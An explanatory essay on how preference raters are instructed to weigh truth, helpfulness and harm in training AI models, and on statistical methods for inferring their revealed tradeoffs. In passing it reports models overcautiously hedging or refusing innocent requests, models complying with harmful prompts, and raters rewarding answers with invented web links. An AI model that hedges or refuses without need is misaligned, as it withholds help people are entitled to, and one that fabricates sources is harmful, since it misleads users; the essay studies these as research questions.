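# Gaps between the priorities raters are told to apply and the tradeoffs their ratings reveal

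## What rating instructions say about honesty, harm and helpfulness

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgement. They pay people to pick the best of two or more answers to the same prompt, and use those picks to adjust the model. These raters (also called labelers, annotators or crowdworkers) usually work from written rating instructions, which describe what makes an answer good. Some instructions also give a prescribed ordering of the criteria, for example by putting truth ahead of helpfulness. Raters' choices also imply an ordering, or at least a set of weights, which may differ from the prescribed one.

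A mismatch can occur because raters disobeyed, because they lacked the time or knowledge to apply the instruction, or because they faithfully followed an instruction that failed to express what the developer wanted. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the developer asked for, which few developers have made public.

### From a choice to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model that OpenAI trained to follow users' requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors first wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used for an initial round of training. They then ranked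 sets of four to nine machine-written answers to a prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a set of nine gives 36 records of one answer being ranked above another. Such records are called preference data.

OpenAI next trained a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a single score r. The gap between two scores is meant to predict which answer a rater would choose:

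$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and will choose answer A about 73% of the time if it scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores to make raters' actual choices more probable. In the last step, InstructGPT writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts InstructGPT towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

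The reward model learns which answer a rater preferred, but not why. A rater who chose an answer because it was true leaves the same record as one who chose it because it sounded confident. OpenAI also collected yes-or-no labels for faults such as invented facts and harmful advice, but the formula that trains the reward model uses only the rankings. The rating instructions therefore affect this kind of training only when they change a rater's choice. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

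### The three criteria

Ouyang and colleagues took the words "helpful, honest and harmless" from an earlier paper by Askell and colleagues. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations include a working definition of each, with "truthful" in place of "honest".

A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps solve the task. It is clearly written and not too long, answers the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it badly, and asks for clarification when a request is too confusing to act on. A truthful answer is accurate and does not mislead, so a summary should not add details that are absent from the original text. A truthful answer should also reject any false premise in the question. OpenAI's example is a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail, to which "It's not totally clear" would be a bad reply. A harmless answer does not cause people physical,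 psychological or social harm, or damage property, the environment or the institutions that people depend on. OpenAI also listed bad real-world advice as harmful.

The last item makes the criteria overlap. An answer that gives the wrong medicine dose is untrue, dangerous and useless to the person who asked, so a rater who rejects it could be applying any of the three. Only a conflict pair, in which each answer is better on a different criterion, shows which criterion the rater gives more weight.

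Ouyang and colleagues replaced "honest" with "truthful" because honesty requires a speaker's statements to match the speaker's beliefs, and they saw no way to determine what a model believes. They instead measured whether the model's statements about the world were true, which a rater can check, at least in principle.

Raters had more trouble with harm. Early in the project they marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI says it dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how the text would eventually be used. Toxic sentences may do damage in a chatbot but help an engineer who is building a toxicity filter, and raters could not tell which case applied. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Oddly, the evaluation instructions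 bring the broad criterion back. When two answers are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters must decide which is more likely to harm an end user, and mark a tie if the task does not make this clear.

### The InstructGPT rule and its exception

When criteria conflict, the evaluation instructions by default rank being truthful and harmless above being helpful for most tasks. Read alone, this looks like a strict priority, which philosophers call lexical: a lower criterion counts only when the answers tie on the higher one. No amount of extra helpfulness could then make up for even a tiny loss of truth.

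OpenAI's rule does allow for such compensation. Raters should prefer the more helpful answer if it meets three conditions together:

- it is much more helpful than the other answer;
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task does not seem to fall in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

In an invented example, a user asks how to keep a pot of basil alive on a windowsill. Answer A explains how much light the plant needs, how to tell when the soil is dry, why the pot needs drainage and where to pinch the stems, but mistakenly adds that basil is native to Italy. Answer B is a single sentence stating that basil needs light and water, which is true but teaches the user almost nothing. A is much more helpful, its error is slight and doesn't affect the plant's survival, and the stakes are low. This meets all the conditions, so the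 rater should choose A, even though a strict priority of truth over helpfulness would favor B.

Now suppose the user has received an eviction notice and asks how to respond. Answer A lists the papers to gather, explains how to find the deadline, describes how to file a reply and says where tenants can get free advice, but it gives the wrong year for when the housing law passed. Answer B says only that the tenant should reply in writing before the deadline, which is correct. The difference in helpfulness is as large as before, and the error is just as trivial. But this is legal advice, so the third condition fails, and under the default the rater should prefer B.

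Many people would find that verdict hard to accept, and the instructions leave some room to disagree. The default applies only to "most" tasks. For borderline cases, OpenAI tells raters to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who is trying to help, and a tenant would surely rather receive A. OpenAI also acknowledges that these tradeoffs can be challenging and tells raters to use their best judgement.

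The rule is better described as a conditional tradeoff, so a rater who picks the less truthful of two answers has not necessarily broken it. Showing a breach would require knowing how far apart the answers were on each criterion and whether the domain was high-stakes. OpenAI also did not define "much" or "slightly" numerically, so two conscientious raters can disagree about the same pair while both follow the rule.

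Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and that a second group, who produced none of it, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). They call these rates quite high given the complexity of the task, and note that researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time. The comparison is fair, but raters choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time, and these raters disagreed on about one judgement in four. The figures also combine easy pairs with hard ones. Raters don't need the rule when one answer is better in every respect, and agreement on conflict pairs, where the rule matters, could be much lower than the average.

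### The opposite order in training

OpenAI used the instructions just described for the final evaluations of InstructGPT, in which raters judged the finished models, and not for labelling the training data. During that labelling, OpenAI had raters treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. The same team of contractors did both jobs, so many of them presumably worked under one ordering and later under its reverse.

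Ouyang and colleagues say they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in their evaluations "since this is what we really care about". Doing the same in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they left the design questions this raised for later work. How much a model should refuse depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests.

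If the InstructGPT preference data favour a helpful but harmful answer over a safe refusal, the raters did what OpenAI asked, and the gap is between OpenAI's instructions and its stated aim. The finished model's behaviour fits this reading. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it mostly does what the user says, even when that could cause harm. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

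There is some reason to think the reversal affected few choices. Under the truth-first evaluation instructions, raters still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time, although its training data came from helpfulness-first judgements. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, 21% against 41%. If the two orderings had disagreed on a large share of ordinary prompts, the training would probably have done worse by the evaluators' standard. However, most of the prompts asked for things like stories, brainstorming and rewriting, where avoiding falsehood and harm seldom conflicts with being helpful, and answers with sexual, violent or harmful content were too rare for the researchers to find significant differences between models. The result is therefore weak evidence about pairs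 of answers where these priorities conflict. The fall in invented facts also can't be confidently attributed to the rankings alone, since the contractors' own sample answers may have caused part of it.

OpenAI also revised the instructions as the project went on, partly because raters had found passages confusing or inconsistent, so the training data do not reflect a single version. For a separate evaluation on prompts that tend to draw out toxic language, raters had to rank continuations by how respectful, plausible and non-toxic they were, with none of the three given priority. There the model trained only on the contractors' sample answers was the least toxic and also the least preferred. The same model scored lowest on how naturally its text continued the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it produced very short or degenerate replies. The instructions allowed raters to mark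 it down for implausibility, so its low ranking does not show that they cared little about toxicity.

InstructGPT also hedged too much, which Ouyang and colleagues trace to their own instructions to raters. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin might break. The researchers had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. They suspect that raters therefore tended to reward hedged answers in general and that the reward model learned to do the same. If so, the raters applied the instruction more broadly than the researchers intended.

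The paper presents this as a suspicion, and as only part of the cause. It gives examples of hedging but no count of how often raters chose a hedged answer over a direct and correct one, which would test the idea. The published evaluation excerpt contains no explicit request for humility, and its Clinton example warns against vagueness where the facts are plain. If the suspicion is correct, one possible remedy would be to tell raters when uncertainty deserves credit.

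### Anthropic's lighter instructions

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took a quite different approach the same year. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they did not aim to define or prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and mostly let raters interpret the words as they saw fit. They reasoned that human feedback is most useful where people have strong intuitions that are hard to write down as rules. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve them as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

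Anthropic also had raters judge helpfulness and harm separately. In one task, raters asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, a method that had side effects on how models learned to refuse. The first stage of collection produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. Neither task asked raters to weigh helpfulness against harm, so the instructions set no priority between the two that ratings could depart from. Any tradeoff a reward model learned from the combined data came from how the two sets were mixed, which Anthropic's researchers decided.

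Honesty had no task of its own and was treated as part of helpfulness. Anthropic told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. But Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking, and they report that raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, which they call probably one of the simplest lies to expose. Raters could have caught a dead link by clicking it. Still, it is hard to call their preference disobedience when the working arrangements, unlike the written instruction, only required them to judge what was visible on the page.

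Anthropic gave its raters some guidance. The interface showed basic instructions in a pop-up window, raters on the helpfulness task could open a longer page with examples, and researchers discussed difficult cases with a core group of around 30 workers in a chat channel. Anthropic selected raters for how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations were, not for whether their choices matched its own.

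Bai and colleagues later compared raters' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers on about 320 examples and found that the two agreed about 63% of the time, which they describe as poor. The ten-point gap between this figure and InstructGPT's 73% doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's detailed instructions, because Anthropic's figure compares raters with researchers and OpenAI's compares raters with one another. OpenAI had also screened its training raters, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement with researchers. Bai and colleagues found that agreement fell as conversations grew more sophisticated, and they suspected that the 320 examples were a poor sample. The lower figure is what one would expect if people interpret undefined words differently, but it cannot show how much fuller instructions would have helped.

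### How little current guidance is public

Both of these accounts date from 2022, and outsiders do not know what instructions raters receive for most assistants now in use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including the instructions a developer gives people who create data for its models. That item is one of 34 "upstream" items, which concern the resources that go into building a model. Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the 34 points, so neither earned the point for instructions. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3, so they probably missed it too, though the totals do not show this directly. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, also lists data acquisition, the group that contains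 the instructions item, among the areas where companies tend to score poorly. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, so companies evidently can disclose this information.

Several developers publish documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but these are not the working instructions that raters receive.

The most detailed recent guidance available to the public is a leaked Apple document. According to Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines*, the confidential 170-page document has raters score each of a digital assistant's replies on following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction, and then compare replies in pairs. In the comparison, truthful and safe answers "should always outrank" misleading or harmful ones, however eloquent or well formatted. This is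 much closer to a strict priority than anything in OpenAI's text. The rating tool partly enforces it by rejecting a top satisfaction score for any answer that is not fully truthful or is even slightly harmful. On a strict reading, the basil answer with its mistake about Italy would lose.

Apple's raters may not read it so strictly. Search Engine Land also reports that an emotionally aware reply might outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better in context, and that Apple, much like OpenAI, suggests raters ask which reply they would rather receive. These passages are consistent with "always" only if the emotionally aware reply is accurate enough not to count as misleading. The account is a trade publication's summary of a document from an anonymous source, and Apple had not answered the publication's request for comment, so the summary's exact wording is weak evidence of what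 the document says.

The leaked document is one of several versions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* dates version 3.1 to September 2024, version 3.2 to November 2024 and version 3.3, the leaked one, to January 2025, with no large changes between them. The news site 9to5Mac, citing Politico, describes a further set from March 2025 with new guidance on topics including diversity policies, elections and vaccines. Apple and its subcontractor denied a change of policy, but AppleInsider notes that they did not deny that the guidelines are regularly updated. Anyone comparing preference data with the rating instructions therefore needs the version in force when the raters made their choices.

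Some shorter instructions are openly available, and they differ in how they order the criteria. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, borrowed in part from OpenAI's guidelines but left out the ranking of criteria. Raters use a scale from 1 to 8 to show which of two answers is more helpful, meaning whichever they personally find more useful, so they can prefer an appealing false answer to a dull true one without breaking any rule. Under Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated sample from a company that supplies expert raters, raters rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness "in that order", which is close to OpenAI's order for training and the opposite of its order for evaluation. They also explain each ranking in writing and mention any tradeoff they made, such as choosing a more accurate answer that might do some harm over a safer but less accurate one.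 When the only record is which answer won, researchers have to infer the weights behind the ratings statistically from many choices.

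## How priorities are inferred from choices between two answers

Researchers who infer weights from choices usually begin with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model. The model's predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Researchers therefore fix the scale by a convention, such as making the scores sum to zero, as *Multi-Attribute Preferences* (2024) does.

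To find out why answers win, researchers can replace the single score with a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria:

$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_T \Delta T + w_H \Delta H + w_S \Delta S)}}$$

Here ΔT is A's lead over B on truth, ΔH is its lead on helpfulness, and ΔS is its lead on safety, meaning the avoidance of harm. A lead is negative when B is better. Fitting the model means finding the weights w that make raters' actual choices most probable, and these weights are the revealed tradeoff. The scores for each criterion can't come from those choices, so they have to come from separate human ratings, experts, or a language model that applies a list of written principles. Any errors in those scores carry over into the weights.

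### What a weight means

The weighted sum in the exponent is the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. If A's lead on one criterion grows by one point and its other leads stay the same, the log-odds rise by that criterion's weight.

Suppose truth has a weight of 2 and helpfulness a weight of 1. If A scores one point higher on truth and B scores two points higher on helpfulness, the log-odds of choosing A are 2 − 2 = 0, and raters should split evenly. One point of truth is worth two of helpfulness. Doubling both weights keeps this ratio the same but makes choices more predictable, so an answer that won 73% of the time would win 88%. The ratio between weights is therefore a better guide to priorities than their size. Even the ratio depends on the units, since scoring truth out of 10 instead of 100 would make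 its weight ten times larger even if the raters' priorities stayed the same.

The formula also makes an option more likely to be chosen the larger its lead over the other. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) applies the Bradley-Terry model to decisions with several criteria and defends this feature. It argues that when an option's value is the sum of its values on separate criteria, the gap between two options measures how strongly someone prefers one to the other.

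Raters may not behave as the formula assumes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) warns that fitting a Bradley-Terry model may not recover the preferences in the data, because those preferences may not have the structure the model assumes. The model requires log-odds to add across comparisons. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time.

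Even a conscientious rater can break this requirement. OpenAI's exception for low-stakes tasks, which lets a much more helpful answer beat a slightly less truthful one, can produce a cycle. Suppose that "slightly" means one point and "much" means at least three, and take these answers:

- A scores 10 for truth and 1 for helpfulness;
- B scores 9 for truth and 4 for helpfulness;
- C scores 8 for truth and 7 for helpfulness.

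The exception favours B over A and C over B. But C is two points less truthful than A, which is more than slight, so the default applies and favours A over C. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and an analyst who fits one anyway might attribute the poor fit to careless raters.

### Why an ordering needs conflict pairs

Only conflict pairs can show which priority raters put first, because a rater who picks an answer that is both truer and more helpful gives nothing up. Other pairs still affect the fitted weights, which can make a dataset look more informative about priorities than it is. Suppose raters choose the true answer 95% of the time when two answers are equally helpful, and the more helpful answer 75% of the time when they are equally true. The fitted weights are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for truth and ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for helpfulness. From these weights, the model predicts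 that raters will choose the true answer in 86% of conflict pairs.

Raters with the opposite ordering could produce the same results on tied pairs. For example, they might put helpfulness strictly first but notice only half of the differences in helpfulness and 90% of the differences in truth, and guess when they notice no difference. On tied pairs, they would pick the more helpful answer 75% of the time and the true answer 95% of the time, as before. On conflict pairs, they would choose the more helpful answer when they noticed the difference in helpfulness, and consider truth only in the other half of cases. The true answer would then win 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of the time, far below the predicted 86%. The prediction fails because the fitted weights reflect how easily these raters notice each kind of difference, not how much they care about it.

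### Strict priority and large weights

A weighted sum always lets a gain on one criterion offset part of a loss on another, which a strict priority does not allow. But if the scales are limited, a large enough weight on the first criterion can rank the answers as a strict priority would.

Say that helpfulness runs from 0 to 4 and truth moves in whole steps. The largest possible lead in helpfulness adds 4w_H to the log-odds, while the smallest possible lead in truth adds w_T. The truer answer has the higher score in every conflict pair only if

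$$w_T > 4w_H$$

If truth has exactly four times the weight of helpfulness, raters choose each answer half the time in the hardest conflict, where one answer is one point truer and the other is four points more helpful. With weights of 5 for truth and 1 for helpfulness, the log-odds of choosing the truer answer are 5 − 4 = 1, so raters still choose the other one 27% of the time. For raters to choose the truer answer 99% of the time, the log-odds have to reach about 4.6, which requires a weight of about 8.6 for truth if helpfulness keeps a weight of 1. If raters should also choose the more helpful answer 99% of the time when truth is tied and helpfulness differs by one point, helpfulness needs a weight of about 4.6 and truth needs about 23.

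This no longer works when truth can vary by any amount. If truth were the share of correct statements in a long answer, one answer could lead by as little as 0.01, and truth would need more than 400 times the weight of helpfulness to decide every conflict. Whatever the weight, a large difference in helpfulness would outweigh a small enough difference in truth.

Economic theory has a similar problem. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert traces the practice of summarising preferences in one number to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. The theorem applies only to preferences that satisfy certain axioms, including continuity. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires that some gamble between A and C be exactly as good as B. Suppose A is true and helpful, B is true but useless, and C is false. Someone who strictly puts truth first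 prefers B to any gamble with even a tiny chance of C, but prefers A once that chance reaches zero, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. Lambert thinks that raters' preferences satisfy essentially none of the axioms, since they drift, depend on framing and cover many dimensions at once.

A developer who prescribes a strict priority should therefore not expect to estimate an infinite weight from the data. On coarse scales, it makes more sense to check how often raters choose the true answer in the hardest conflicts. A rate well below 100% still needs an explanation.

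### How different raters produce the same 40%

In a hypothetical set of answer pairs, each pair has one true answer and one that is false but more helpful. The instructions put truth first, but raters choose the true answer 40% of the time.

Perhaps these raters always put truth first but notice only 40% of the errors. When they miss an error, both answers look true to them, so they quite properly choose the more helpful one. Or perhaps they notice every error and choose the more helpful answer anyway in 60% of pairs. Either way, the fitted log-odds for the true answer are

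$$\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} = -0.41$$

If the true answer leads by one point on truth and trails by one on helpfulness, the fitted weight for helpfulness exceeds the weight for truth by 0.41. This difference fairly summarizes raters who knowingly chose helpfulness, but it badly misrepresents raters who would have rejected every false answer if they had spotted the error. Collecting a million more pairs of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise.

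How often the true answer wins can be observed, but it depends on two unknowns. If raters detect a share d of errors and follow the ordering for a share f of those they detect, the true answer wins d × f of the time. Raters who detect 80% of errors and put truth first in half of those cases also choose the true answer 40% of the time. Lambert recounts that the economist Amartya Sen made the general point in 1973 that a choice is not the same as a preference.

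Misunderstood instructions and unstable preferences can also produce the 40% figure. The table gives one way each explanation could lead to it, along with a relevant test.

| Explanation | How it could produce 40% | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters did not see the difference | They put truth first but notice 40% of errors | Expert labels | Raters mark answers as accurate that experts mark as false |
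| Raters rejected the ordering | They notice every error but choose helpfulness in 60% of pairs | Flagged errors | The share stays near 40% when raters can see the errors |
| Raters followed an ambiguous or different instruction | 40% of them think truth comes first and 60% think helpfulness does | Changed instructions | A clearer instruction moves the share sharply |
| Raters had no stable preference | 80% of them choose at random and 20% always choose the more helpful answer | Repeated items | Raters repeat their own choices only about 60% of the time |

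### Testing the explanations

Expert labels show that an answer contains an error but not whether a rater missed it, so researchers also need the rater's own judgement of each answer's accuracy. It is best to collect this before the choice or from other raters in the same pool, because someone who has just picked an answer may be reluctant to call it false. It also helps to compare obvious errors with subtle ones. If raters choose the true answer far more often when the error is obvious, missed errors probably explain much of the gap.

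Raters can also miss consequences that the answers do not show. *RLHS* (2026) tested a method that shows evaluators plausible simulated outcomes of the advice before asking for their feedback. The settings were marketplace interactions, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Models trained on this feedback were substantially better aligned than models trained with ordinary RLHF. This suggests that ordinary evaluators lacked information they would have used, although better models are only indirect evidence of how individual choices changed.

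A more direct test is to mark every error in the same pairs and have a new group of similar raters choose between the answers. Marking the errors sets d to 1, so the share of true answers chosen equals f. If that share rises from 40% to 50%, then f is 0.5 and the original raters must have detected 80% of the errors. If it rises to 100%, the original raters already accepted the ordering. However, raters can also infer from the marks that the researchers care about errors, and may change their choices to please them. Researchers could reduce this effect by marking omissions and unclear passages as well.

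Raters who can see an error and still choose the false answer may be rejecting the instruction, or they may have understood it differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so raters with the same values may disagree about an answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and traced most disagreements to factors such as underspecified tasks and response style. Ambiguity is therefore a plausible explanation for choosing a false answer whenever a prompt leaves room for interpretation, although disagreement between raters is not the same as departure from an instruction.

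To test for ambiguity, researchers can randomly assign raters to different instructions and give everyone the same pairs. One version might say that truth comes first even when the other answer is much more useful, and another might leave the order open. Some evidence suggests that wording alone can shift choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways to make people express preferences as a given mathematical model assumes. Every form of training the researchers tried led to a better-aligned reward function. Changing only the question also helped for both target models when outcomes involved no chance, but for only one when outcomes were partly random. These models concern how people judge numerical returns, so the study does not show how far a new instruction would shift choices between truth and helpfulness.

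OpenAI unintentionally came close to testing whether instructions change raters' choices when it reversed the order of priorities it gave contractors between training and evaluation. But the contractors judged different answers in the two stages, so a change in their choices would not show that the instructions had caused it.

Pooling ratings collected under different instructions makes raters' priorities even harder to infer. *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects feedback but is missing from the data used to train the preference model. Its examples include raters with different preferences and the combination of data labelled by different criteria. If 40% of raters followed a truth-first rule and the rest a helpfulness-first rule, the pooled weights would describe a compromise that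 no individual rater made. Recording which instruction each rater saw would solve this particular problem with little effort.

Researchers can test whether raters' preferences are stable by having them judge the same pairs twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two replies they would rather receive, and ten of them judged some of the pairs again three days later. They chose the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

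A 68% rate of repeated choices can still reflect a real preference. If a rater picks a particular one of two answers with probability p each time, and the two choices are independent, the chance of repeating a choice is p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Raters who favour one answer four times out of five would therefore be this inconsistent, and their choices would still be well worth learning from. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference of this kind can be defensible. They are concerned about ratings that reflect no preference at all, or that follow irrelevant features such as the order of presentation.

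They recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. However, a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will still pass a repetition test, and so will one who overlooks the same error twice.

### Correlated criteria, rare errors and length

Preference data can also distort the weights even when raters see everything and follow a clear instruction. The most basic cause is correlation between criteria. If the truer answer in a pair is nearly always the more helpful one, there is little basis for dividing the weight between truth and helpfulness. Small changes in the data can then raise one weight and lower the other while the predictions hardly change.

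In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied what makes people judge a request harmful. They asked 100 people to score each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harm, then fitted a regression on features such as the type of harmful action and its effects. To limit the overlap between features, they kept each feature's variance inflation factor below 5. At a factor of 5, the other features would predict 80% of a feature's variation, and the standard error of its weight would be about 2.2 times what it would be if the features were unrelated.

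Li and colleagues' results also show that weights are easy to misread. "Psychological harm" received a negative coefficient, so prompts with more of it received lower harm scores when the other features were held constant. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people weigh immediate, tangible dangers more heavily. It does not show that the raters thought psychological harm made a request safer, and a negative weight on truth in preference data would call for similar caution.

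Rare errors also make the estimate less precise. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 pairs contain a conflict between truth and helpfulness, and that raters choose the true answer in 12 of them. The estimate is again 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 25% to 58%, so either criterion could weigh more. Truth can also decide at most 3% of the choices, so it would explain little of the overall pattern even if raters cared about it a great deal. Researchers can build or select more conflict pairs on purpose, but the results will then describe those pairs rather than everyday use.

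Length is perhaps the hardest confound to handle. Lambert includes it among the many features that a reward model combines into a single number, along with tone, format and the rater's culture. A longer answer can be more helpful because it covers more ground, but it also has more chances to be wrong. If raters give a true answer a weight of 1 and every extra 100 words a weight of 1.41, and the false answer in each pair is 100 words longer, the log-odds for the true answer are 1 − 1.41 = −0.41, and it wins 40% of the time. An analyst who left out length would wrongly conclude that these raters gave truth a negative weight.

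Adding length to the model helps only if some pairs break the pattern, for instance because the true answer is longer. Even then, the analyst has to decide what length stands for, because if the extra words contain useful information, controlling for length removes part of what made the answer helpful. If the developer has the resources, a cleaner approach would be to edit each pair so that the two answers differ in truth but otherwise match in length and content.

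### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues use ideas from survey research to ask how much of the existing data reflects preferences at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from preferences that raters construct on the spot, artifacts such as misreading the task, and genuine preferences, which may also be somewhat unsettled.

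They looked for all of these in two datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies during their own conversations, they found 136 pairs of scores in which one rater had scored replies to nearly the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The replies were identical in only 65 of these pairs, and in only 44 did they also come from the same model. This narrowing matters because a rater should give different scores to a good and a bad reply to the same question.

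In one of the remaining 44 cases, a rater scored a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classed as non-attitudes, which they count as support for their categories. But they used the type of content to help decide the category, so this pattern partly results from their method. They acknowledge that a sample of only inconsistent cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are.

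The constructed preferences matter more for tradeoffs. One rater scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and 54. People could see the reply as balanced or as evasive, and the rater may have applied a different criterion each time. If so, no fixed set of weights would describe even this one rater.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for seven pairs of similar ones. They judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, yet the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request about boron levels. In each of the other four pairs, they thought one prompt was clearly more harmful, but the other scored more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of 392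 comparisons.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. Relying so heavily on one person's judgement is especially questionable because raters scored the two reactor prompts about 15 points apart on average. If most raters see a difference between the prompts, there may be one.

The paper's best-known result concerns what happens when researchers remove inconsistent raters. For this, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variance they would expect from random sets of prompts scored by the same person:

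$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across random prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than raters above it. According to the main text, removing the high-inconsistency raters flips the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

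The appendix gives different numbers. There, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and compared majority labels from the whole pool with labels from each half. Labels flipped for 17 prompts (11.3% of 150) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts together come to 18.7%, so the headline figure may add the two comparisons, or it may rest on a smaller set of prompts. If all 150 prompts count, filtering out inconsistent raters changed 11.3% of the labels.

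Dropping one of two equal halves would shift the overall mean rating by about 6.6 points, half the 13.19-point difference between the halves' means. The abstract similarly overstates the effect of filtering, putting the shift at over 13 points.

A deeper problem is that the ratio does not measure whether raters would repeat their own scores. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to range from benign to plainly harmful requests, though most of its prompts fall in the middle. A rater might score five prompts on one theme at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from mild to severe. If that rater's scores are equally spread out across the whole dataset, the ratio is about 1 and the rater looks inconsistent. A rater who gives every prompt in the theme about 85 looks very consistent. Filtering by this measure may therefore remove some of the raters who distinguish more carefully between prompts.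 The same flaw could explain part of the link with severity, since a strict rater whose scores cluster near the top of the scale has little room to vary within a harmful theme.

The flips also need a baseline. Many PluriHarms prompts are borderline by design, so their majority labels might change if researchers kept any random half of the raters, and the paper does not test this. There is also no independent standard showing that the stricter labels are more accurate. And because the raters scored single prompts and were not told to rank one criterion above another, the flips do not measure departures from a prescribed ordering.

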